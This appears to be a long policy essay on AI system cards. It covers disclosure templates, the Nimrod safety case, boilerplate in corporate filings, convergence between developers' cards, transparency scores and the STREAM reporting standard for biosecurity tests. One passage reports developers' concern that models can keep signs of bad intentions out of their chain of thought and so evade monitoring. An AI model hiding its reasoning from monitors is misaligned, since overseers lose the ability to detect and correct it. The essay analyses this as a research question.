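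The psychologists attributed the result to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A diagram with no ignition branch brings few ignition faults to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two rival explanations. One was ambiguity, since someone who sees no ignition branch might put an electrical fault under "battery". The other was credibility, since someone who trusts whoever drew the diagram might reasonably suppose that it shows the main causes. To test credibility, they varied how believable the story behind the diagram was.

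Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that earlier explanations cannot fully account for this pattern. They proposed that people start by giving every category equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found that the categories offered biased people's estimates in this way. The bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

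The car figures suggest that equal shares can't be the whole explanation either. Someone who divided the failures evenly would give a total of 57% to four of the seven categories in the full diagram and 25% to the one category that replaces them in the shorter diagram, a gap of 32 percentage points. The two groups of students fell short by 33 and 38 points, even though they clearly didn't divide the failures evenly. The mechanics fell short by 23 points, which a partial pull towards equal shares could produce.

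If readers forget risks that a card doesn't list, reminding them of particular omissions should help. If they tend to give each heading an equal share of the risk, the number of headings matters in itself, and a card with ten sections on weapons and one on everything else would make weapons look like most of the danger.

Later work supports the equal-shares effect but suggests it is smaller. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several older experiments with 603 Americans. In one, people judge the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of next week. Asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, they tend to start from a half, since it either will be or won't. Asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to start from one in seven. Ding and Feldman found the effect in most of the situations they tried.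 Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, notes that seven of the eleven effects Ding and Feldman estimated were in the same direction as the originals but smaller. Ding and Feldman did not rerun the car experiment.

Knowledge seems to help in the car experiment's setting too. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject made more accurate estimates from a shortened fault tree, though they still did not fully adjust for what it left out. A specialist who reads every system card will probably notice more gaps than a customer who reads one. But unlike the experiment's participants, neither has to divide 100 failures among categories. A reader who never puts a number on the remaining danger may make a different mistake, or none.

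### When the document separates from the work

A developer may also adopt the expected document while its staff go on as before. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the classic account of how this happens, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders regard them as signs of a well-run organisation. The procedures bring legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they help anyone do the job. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, the organisation can keep it formally without following it in practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Because close inspection would expose the gap, such organisations tend to avoid it and ask others to trust them.

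*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three reasons organisations in the same field come to resemble one another: pressure from laws and powerful partners, imitation when nobody is sure what works, and the shared training of professionals who move between employers. All three are easy to find among AI developers. California's law recognises the system card as a way to comply, a new company unsure what to publish can copy OpenAI or Anthropic, and safety researchers move between companies. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to grow alike even without evidence that the common form made them more effective.

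If both papers are right, the spread of system cards is poor evidence that the cards work. It doesn't show that the cards are empty either, because companies might all be copying a good test. The papers are theoretical, and they explain how an empty document could spread but not how often that happens.

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated the loss for the British government in *The Nimrod Review*. The Nimrod already had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The aerospace company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn it up, and the defence firm QinetiQ had an independent role.

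The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Haddon-Cave review reproduced in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors and blamed "incompetence, complacency and cynicism". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", a phrase that Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* also quotes.

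In a 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave said the Nimrod's safety case had produced a large amount of paperwork calling the aircraft safe but had missed obvious risks. The paperwork may also have done harm. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* points out that it gave a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing safety. The article also quotes Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a British rail disaster, as saying that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

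The Nimrod case is awkward evidence against templates, because fire was the kind of danger the safety case existed to find, so a missing heading was not to blame. A safety case is also much more open than a checklist, because its authors have to argue that the system is safe. The EU asks AI developers for an argument of this kind in its Model Report. The Nimrod case shows that replacing headings with an argument offers little protection if the authors have already decided on the conclusion.

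Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the Nimrod's fire risks and prevented its loss. One disaster cannot show how often such documents fail, but according to Aerossurance, he also found problems with "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases.

### Text that would fit any company

Decoupling is hard to see from outside, but boilerplate shows in the text, and accounting researchers have looked for it in thousands of company filings. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required most listed American companies to describe their most significant risks in their annual reports. Companies have a legal reason to include many warnings, because American law gives forecasts some protection from shareholder lawsuits if meaningful cautions accompany them.

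Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence measured the trend in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017), which covers annual reports from 1996 to 2013. To measure boilerplate, they looked for sentences containing phrases common across companies' reports. They also checked how much text each company had carried over from the year before, and measured specificity by counting references to particular people, places, organisations and amounts. Over the period, the reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific, and the share of boilerplate grew. New requirements explained most of the extra length, and three topics, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all of it.

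Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu applied a similar measure of specificity to the risk sections alone in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016). They counted the specific names, places, dates, amounts and percentages in each section and divided the total by the section's length. By this measure, "we depend on a small number of suppliers" would score nothing, while "we buy 70% of our chips from one plant in Taiwan" would score for the percentage and the place. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts could better judge the companies' underlying risk.

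The measure would need care with system cards, because a card that named 40 benchmarks and gave a percentage for each would look highly specific even if the tests were poor or had little to do with the danger in question. Shared wording can also be useful. It makes two developers' descriptions of the same test easier to compare, and a risk that hasn't changed since last year needs no new description.

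The risk sections of annual reports carry information, even though boilerplate makes it harder to find. John Campbell and colleagues, in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about risk and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced.

The American rule requires companies to say which risks matter most, without giving them a fixed list to cover. They respond with a lot of text that could appear in any company's report. Critics can't blame this boilerplate on too narrow a list. If anything, it supports McCaslin and colleagues' preference for asking about particulars, which a developer can't copy from another company's card.

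### Would the risks surface without a template?

Defenders of templates can reply that developers who choose what to put in their system cards also leave things out, as several did with training data in 2023. Without a template, readers would have no more reason to expect results on risks that few developers test for.

We should therefore compare what developers do about an unlisted risk when they have a template with what they would do without one. Lu's study comes closest, because it follows reported and unreported aspects of care from before public scores were introduced to afterwards. The car experiment compares a long list with a short one. Every group that Slovic and colleagues describe had a diagram, and people with no list at all might think of even fewer causes. If so, the experiment supports adding branches to the diagram, or sections to the template.

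None of this evidence comes from AI developers, and they differ from the organisations in these studies in ways that could make them either less or more likely to neglect unlisted risks. A nursing home has limited staff hours, so time spent on one resident's exercises must come from something else. An AI company that is growing quickly can hire people for the listed risks without taking them off other work. But the needs of elderly residents change slowly, while a new model may pose a danger that nobody had thought of when the template was written, so any fixed list will need frequent revision.

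Template writers can also reward the search for unlisted risks, which the EU's code already requires. In the first row of the effort table, raising the gain from unlisted risks to 1.5 as well would bring effort on both kinds of risk to 1.00, more than the developer put into either before the template. Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered how an employer should divide tasks among workers. A developer could give the search to a separate team that doesn't have to complete the standard sections, so the two tasks compete less for the same people's time.

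Regulators would still need a way to tell a serious search for dangers from a routine one. The Nimrod's safety case was supposed to be such a search, but it was completed without identifying the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

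## How alike published system cards are

OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards are largely growing alike, and their newest ones cover many of the same topics in a similar order. Other developers' documents differ much more in length and form, although supporters and critics of templates both tend to assume that system cards in general are already growing alike. Cards now include more about weapons, hacking and loss of control, and less about bias and environmental costs.

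### Which topics the cards share

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). One system card covers both. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through both companies' cards section by section, Anthropic's in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

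| Developer | Document | Main sections or subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Safety overview; preparedness assessment; model safety and behaviour; alignment and monitorability |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Include model training; tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy; cyber; safeguards and harmlessness; agentic safety; model welfare |
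| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Include model information; known limitations; mitigations; safety performance |
| xAI | Grok 4, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives less detail than the first two cards, partly because it is meant to give only "essential information". The company publishes the full results of its most serious safety tests in separate reports and summarises them in its model cards. One of these reports, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework, Google's equivalent of Anthropic's policy), explains how the company picked the weapons scenarios it tests for and states that its estimates of the possible harm are highly uncertain. Anyone who compared only the documents called "model card" or "system card" would wrongly conclude that Google had left most of this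 out.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sorts the dangers into two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control. Google and xAI have both published newer cards, which Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, includes in its index. Meta has used yet another title, the "Safety & Preparedness Report", for its Muse Spark model.

Despite these differences in form, the documents share core content. The Google column in the table below combines the model card and the separate safety report.

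| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overall capability score based on Epoch AI's index | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model welfare | No | Yes | No | No |

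The three topics that all four developers cover are the ones they treat as most dangerous in their own safety frameworks. The new laws did not create this overlap. xAI published its Grok 4 card a month before California's governor signed SB 53, and OpenAI's GPT-4 card already had sections on weapons and cybersecurity in March 2023.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards have also become alike in smaller ways. Both companies used to put the tests that their frameworks require at the end of the card. These tests were the ninth and last section of Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and section 9 or 10 of OpenAI's cards in July and September 2026. They are section 2 in both companies' November cards. Both November cards also include a score (OECI for OpenAI, AECI for Anthropic) based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks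 into one number. Both include work by outside groups, with METR reporting on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2 and the UK's AI Security Institute on misaligned behaviour in GPT-6.2.

The two companies also share a new worry, that models could learn to keep signs of bad intentions out of the long chain of thought they now write before answering. Developers monitor the chain of thought for these signs, and the monitoring fails if the model leaves them out. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in this reasoning. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was better at this than the model before it.

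The two companies could have arrived at similar cards without copying each other, because they build similar products, face similar dangers and use some of the same outside testers. But shared dangers don't easily explain why both moved the same section to the same place.

Two cards that cover the same topics can also differ in the quality of their arguments. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and examines whether an outsider can follow each step from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk.

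### Putting a number on the overlap

A simple way to measure the likeness of two cards is to count the topics they share and divide by the number of topics that appear in either. Statisticians call this the Jaccard index:

overlap = topics in both cards ÷ topics in at least one card

The result is 0 if the cards share no topics and 1 if they cover exactly the same topics. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has ten main sections and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 card has nine, which leaves nine and eight to compare without the introductions. The Anthropic card is a year older, but at least five of its nine sections still appear in the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

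| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Model safety | Safeguards and harmlessness |
| Robustness | Agentic safety |
| Hallucinations | Honesty |
| Alignment | Alignment assessment |
| Preparedness | Tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Model data and training | – |
| Internal deployment | – |
| Health | – |
| Monitorability | – |
| – | Cyber capabilities |
| – | Reward hacking |
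| – | Model welfare |

Five of the twelve topics match, an overlap of 0.42. This is an original count from the two contents pages, and another reader might pair the sections differently. For example, OpenAI's "Robustness" section covers both jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injection, while Anthropic's "Agentic safety" section matches it mainly on prompt injection.

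The measured overlap between the two cards depends heavily on how strict the matching is. No two of these headings are identical, so a word-for-word comparison gives an overlap of 0. A looser rule would count a topic as shared if the other card covers it anywhere. This would bring the overlap to seven out of twelve, or 0.58, because it also counts the cyber tests that OpenAI reports under "Preparedness" and the training data that Anthropic describes in its introduction.

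OpenAI's cards show how misleading headings can be. The company reorganised its card between September and November 2026, going from ten main sections to four, and only the heading "Safety Overview" stayed the same. The two versions have thirteen different headings between them, so the overlap in exact wording is 1 ÷ 13, or 0.08. But much of the material had only moved. Training data and internal deployment went into the overview, and jailbreaks went into the safeguards part of the preparedness section. A regulator who wanted to know whether cards were converging would have to compare their contents, because matching headings by computer would give a badly wrong answer.

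### Length and where the pages go

The index also treats very unequal sections as equal. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card of a page or two, but the lengths quoted in July 2026 ranged from 26 to 319 pages. The longest was Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of it on the forum LessWrong, confirms the figure. Its successor was shorter but still ran to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Free Systems counts about 28,000 words in the GPT-6 Astra card, which would take nearly two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

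The sections from the overview up to preparedness take up 67 pages of the Astra card, according to its contents page.

| Section of the GPT-6 Astra card | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Safety overview | 2 |
| Model data and training | 1 |
| Internal deployment | Less than 1 |
| Model safety | 6 |
| Robustness | 4 |
| Health | 2 |
| Hallucinations | 1 |
| Alignment | 23 |
| Monitorability | 28 |

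Alignment and monitorability account for about three-quarters of these pages. Anthropic's priorities were similar a year earlier. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, the alignment assessment filled 65 of the 147 pages, the tests under the company's scaling policy filled 25, and model welfare filled 9. The two companies' cards are more alike when compared by page length than by number of sections, because each company's longest section on the model's behaviour covers the same subject.

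OpenAI's Astra card devotes only part of a page to training data. It describes the datasets as diverse and mentions filtering to reduce personal information, in sentences that could appear in almost any developer's card. OpenAI introduces them with the words "Like OpenAI's other models", which suggests that the description isn't specific to Astra.

Longer cards give specialists more to check, but even some of the most dedicated skip parts of them. Mowshowitz leaves out whatever looks as expected, reasoning that much of a card has to be included in case something goes wrong. The LessWrong review of Fable 5 omits material that had changed little since Anthropic's previous three cards. Free Systems lists cards for seven Anthropic models between April and September 2026, so anyone following the company closely would have faced a new model almost every month.

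A card's text can also change after publication. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card has six entries for September 2026 alone. The company clarified how its alignment tests related to training, removed a chart it thought confusing, and corrected the scores on a health benchmark it had set up wrongly. It also added appendices on other models and on a line of always-on agents. Publishing corrections is good practice, but two people who cite "the GPT-6 Astra card" may have read different figures, so a comparison between cards should give the date of each version.

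### What OpenAI added and dropped

OpenAI's GPT-4 card of March 2023 listed twelve areas of risk. By September 2026 about half of them still had a recognisable heading.

| Risk area in the GPT-4 card, 2023 | Where it is in the GPT-6 Astra card, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Own section |
| Harmful content | Model safety |
| Conventional and unconventional weapons | Preparedness, for biological and chemical weapons |
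| Cybersecurity | Preparedness |
| Risky emergent behaviours | Alignment and monitorability |
| Interactions with other systems | Part of alignment, on contact between AI agents |
| Unfair treatment of different groups | No heading |
| Disinformation and influence operations | No heading |
| Privacy | No heading |
| Economic impacts | No heading |
| Acceleration (competitive pressure to build AI faster) | No heading |
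| Overreliance | No heading; tests of emotional reliance for users under 18 |

The headings OpenAI has kept mostly cover dangerous things the model might do or help someone else do, while those it has dropped mostly cover gradual effects on society. It has replaced them with sections on health, the protection of teenagers, prompt injection, and its internal use of new models before release.

A company may still be testing after a heading disappears from its system cards. In the GPT-4 card of 2023, overreliance meant trusting the model's answers too much. OpenAI now tests whether its models encourage teenagers to depend on them emotionally, a related danger that had no section in the GPT-4 card. It reports the results in one line of a table of six categories.

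Bias disappeared from the section headings only recently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, published in July 2026, still had a section called "Bias Evaluations". It contained one test, of fairness towards the individual user, and the next section began on the same page. The same card's tests of biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities took up about 11 pages each. Two months later, the contents of OpenAI's Astra card listed nine sections before "Preparedness", and none had bias in its title.

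### Less detail on social impacts

The decline is not confined to OpenAI. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. The study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the largest survey of what such reports contain on social impacts. It covers seven topics:

- bias and stereotypes,
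- sensitive content such as hate speech,
- unequal performance for different groups,
- environmental costs,
- privacy,
- financial costs,
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

The team scored the reports from 0 to 3 for the amount of detail given on each topic. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77. Third-party sources, which were mostly research papers and public leaderboards, averaged 2.64.

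That gap is real, but the comparison favours the third-party papers. Reuel and colleagues found many of them by searching for evaluations on one topic at a time, and kept mainly those that had passed peer review. A paper found by searching for work on bias will naturally cover bias in detail, whereas a developer's release report has to cover everything and may have been written in a hurry. The 186 reports come from universities, governments and nonprofits as well as companies, so 0.77 is not a score for frontier developers in particular.

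The average score for environmental reporting fell from 3.0 in late 2021 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Scores for bias reporting also fell, but recovered somewhat in the last quarter of the study.

The first environmental figure is an average of only two models, both of which must have received the top score. One more model with a score of 0 would have lowered it to 2.0. Quarterly averages also depend on which companies release models that quarter, so they can fall when secretive companies join the field, even if no developer discloses less than before. The rebound in bias reporting could also be an accident of who released models. The figure of 0.18 is harder to dismiss. If every report that mentioned the environment scored at least 1, at least 82% of that quarter's reports must have scored 0.

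At least one company also stopped disclosing what it used to, which a change in the mix of companies can't explain. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024. It did not in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers to find out why they report so little. The developers said social impacts got low priority unless reporting them helped to sell the product or a rule required it. Lu similarly found that nursing homes put effort into whatever the public scores covered. The evidence about developers is weaker, because nobody has shown that they moved people from work on bias or energy to weapons tests. Secrecy may also be part of the explanation, since publishing energy use helps rivals estimate how much computing power a company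 used for training.

Outsiders can supply some of the missing information by testing a finished model for bias, as many of the third-party papers did. But only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the infrastructure cost, or how it treated the workers who moderated the content. When a system card leaves these sections empty, the public usually has no reliable information on them.

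### What scorecards reward

Scorecards are meant to penalise developers for gaps in disclosure. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. It is itself a template, with 100 indicators ranging from the sources of training data to the rules for users. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

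The index has had some success in getting companies to publish more. For the 2024 edition, the team asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and 14 did. On average, each disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Several companies set up internal procedures for answering the questions. Supporters of templates would predict these results, because companies that knew what readers wanted were willing to supply much of it.

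The progress did not last. In 2025 the average fell to about 41 across 13 companies. Part of the fall comes from the index itself, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Fewer companies cooperated too, and the team had to gather the information on six of them itself. The changes for companies that took part in both years varied widely:

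| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

New questions could easily explain a drop of two or five points, but they explain less convincingly why Meta lost half its score and Mistral lost more than two-thirds.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, were in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The seven companies in the middle averaged 36, compared with 78 for the top three and 15 for the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one. A company in that position would answer the least burdensome questions and stop once it matched its rivals.

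The suggestion fits the scores, but so do other explanations. Large developers face lawsuits over training data and have valuable secrets to protect, which might keep their disclosure at a similar level whether or not anyone ranked them. Fear of a low rank clearly doesn't work on every developer, since xAI came joint last with 14 points.

The index provides some further evidence of convergence between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except two, which covered a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems and the policy on keeping and deleting data. It also satisfied some that OpenAI did not. Amazon and Google formed a second pair with similar practices. Although the large developers had similar totals, they did not all satisfy the same indicators.

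The system cards shared some omissions. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, although a model trained on the questions can score highly without having the ability being tested. Companies generally published plenty of test results, but often too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the work.

The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. IBM came first with 95 points, a record for the index, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers. Business customers can ask for information before they sign a contract. That agrees with what developers told Reuel and colleagues, and it suggests that a few large buyers who insist on seeing the energy figures or the bias tests might get companies to disclose more than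 a ranking does.

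## Whether the same heading reports the same measurement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all report on biological and chemical weapons, but readers can't tell from this alone whose model is most dangerous, because the companies may have run different tests, or the same test in different ways.

| What developers share | Example | What a reader can compare | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
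| A common heading | "Biological and chemical capabilities" | Whether each developer covers the subject | The questions, the tests and the amount of detail |
| A common question | "How many items did the test have?" | Whether each developer answered, and how fully | The tests |
| A common test | The same virology problems, set and marked in the same way | The scores | How hard each developer tried to get a good score |

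OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards resemble each other mostly in their headings. The American laws require developers to answer a few of the same questions, but not to run the same tests. People who want to compare models usually want to compare scores, which requires common tests.

### The questions in STREAM

The first version of STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for reporting chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria in six groups.

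| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test is about; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version of the model; the safeguards switched on; the prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score; the margin of error; the number of runs |
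| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, and who they were |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The overall conclusion; the results that would have changed it |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply only when people mark the answers, and another three only when an AI model does. Three apply only when the developer compares the model with humans, and two only when it doesn't. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23.

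A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. For test length, for example, the minimum is stating how many questions the model answered. A developer that used only part of a longer test must also give the original length and explain how it chose the questions, since choosing the hardest ones would lower the model's score.

Other criteria cover details that could distort a comparison between companies. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders recognised answers from their own family of models and gave them higher marks. If OpenAI and Google each used its own model as the grader, both companies' scores could be inflated, possibly by different amounts. STREAM therefore requires developers to name the grading model and to report whether anyone checked its marks against those of human experts.

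STREAM covers only the reporting, so full marks do not make a test good or a model safe.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. The reports came out between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they describe. The companies wrote them before STREAM existed, so a low mark doesn't mean a company ignored the standard.

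For most of the tests, two analysts separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons, though only one analyst did this first round for Gemini. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, with a majority vote in the few cases they couldn't resolve. The researchers sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were hardly neutral about whether they were the right ones.

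Reed and colleagues also recorded the best mark that any test in the reports earned on each criterion. By this generous measure, the tests together at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight, far more than any single test did.

| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best mark from any test in any report | 16 of 23 | 70% |
| o3, ProtocolQA (questions on laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
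| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The totals vary because not every criterion applies to every test.

The gap between the top row and the others suggests that each company could have improved its report a good deal by copying its rivals. All three ran some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems from the biosecurity group SecureBio about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Only Google gave margins of error for its scores, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores, so nobody could compare all three results using both pieces of information.

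Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications to Google's chart and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. They point out that the comparison on the virology test is flawed, because the experts took a harder version than the model did.

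None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete description of the evidence that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest to giving the last of these, because it published a threshold for each test, but it did not explain how it would combine the results into a verdict.

A missing sample question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons from the consulting firm Deloitte, and its description does not make clear whether they require recalling facts or planning a series of steps. With only 33 questions, a score of 60% also has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way from chance alone, so a rival model that scored 70% might be no better.

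Developers may withhold test questions to protect trade secrets, to keep dangerous details private, or to keep the questions out of later models' training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a company can publish one question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. One question also reveals far less than a whole test.

### One virology test, two formats

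OpenAI gave o3 a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single answer to each question. Both o3 and an older model, o1, scored 59%, so a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at this kind of laboratory troubleshooting.

SecureBio recommends a different version, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the same two models that way, o3 was clearly ahead.

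| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 59% | 59% | None |
| Choose every correct answer | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have hit a ceiling, beyond which a better model scores no higher. A ceiling as low as 59% is possible because scores can level off well below 100% if some of a test's questions have wrong or disputed answers. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, and SecureBio ran its own tests, so those differences may account for some of the nine points.

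Random guessing succeeds much less often in the harder format. On a question with five possible answers, a model that guesses will be right 20% of the time if it picks one answer, but only about 3% of the time if it picks a set of answers, because there are 31 non-empty sets to choose from.

Requiring all five answers to be right also magnifies small differences between models. Suppose a model judges each answer independently and is right about each with probability q. It then gets the whole question right with probability q⁵, so a model with q = 0.81 would score 35% and one with q = 0.85 would score 44%. This is a simplification, but it shows how a four-point difference in the underlying skill could produce the nine-point difference that SecureBio found. Depending on the scoring, the same two models could be zero, four or nine points apart.

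Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on the version with several correct answers, while Google and OpenAI used the single-answer version. The three companies' virology scores therefore come from two different tasks. The difference can also mislead readers about a single model, since someone who saw 59% for o3 in one document and 44% in another might think it had got worse.

OpenAI named the single-answer format in its report, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but OpenAI didn't warn readers that the format might hide an improvement. It did better with ProtocolQA, where it clearly explained that it had replaced multiple choice with open-ended answers, which made the test harder. STREAM requires a developer that departs from the recommended version of a test to disclose the change and briefly justify it.

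Readers would have known from that disclosure not to compare the scores, but to give them comparable scores, OpenAI would also have had to run the other version.

### What has changed in OpenAI's newer cards

Reed and colleagues recommended repeating their exercise on later models, and their 2025 marks may not apply to the cards of late 2026. OpenAI's recent cards show progress on some of the same points.

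OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a model tested on medicinal chemistry, genomics and other life-science research, has sections called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" and "ProtocolQA Open-Ended". Readers can now see from the headings which format OpenAI used. For virology, it used multi-select, the harder format.

OpenAI also sorts the biology tests in its GPT-6.2 card by purpose. Some help to decide whether the model has reached the company's "High" danger level, others help to decide whether it has reached "Critical", and the rest are for information only. This helps with a STREAM criterion on whether a result is important to the safety verdict. Readers can give less weight to a surprising score on an information-only test.

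The biology section of that card is about 16 pages long, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its descriptions of several new tests. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI says that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee, and that it considers EUREKA-Bench a useful proxy for that ability.

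These descriptions include details that STREAM calls for, such as the number of items, where they came from and why the test is relevant to a threat. But OpenAI built both tests for internal use, and Bio-Probe depends on results that nobody else has seen. Other developers can't run Bio-Probe on their own models, so however well OpenAI describes it, readers can't use it to compare GPT-6.2 with Claude or Gemini. The advantage of private questions is that a model can't have memorised the answers during training.

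OpenAI could have made all these changes without STREAM. Clearer headings also don't mean that a card meets the seven criteria that every report missed in 2025. Someone would have to read the text of each test, as Reed and colleagues did, to see whether it includes a sample question or a full account of elicitation.

Even two cards from the same company may not be comparable. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders, datasets and tests change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the new safety scores directly with those in earlier cards. OpenAI retested some older models to include them in the same tables as Astra. Their new scores may differ from those published at launch, partly because OpenAI may have tested later versions of the models.

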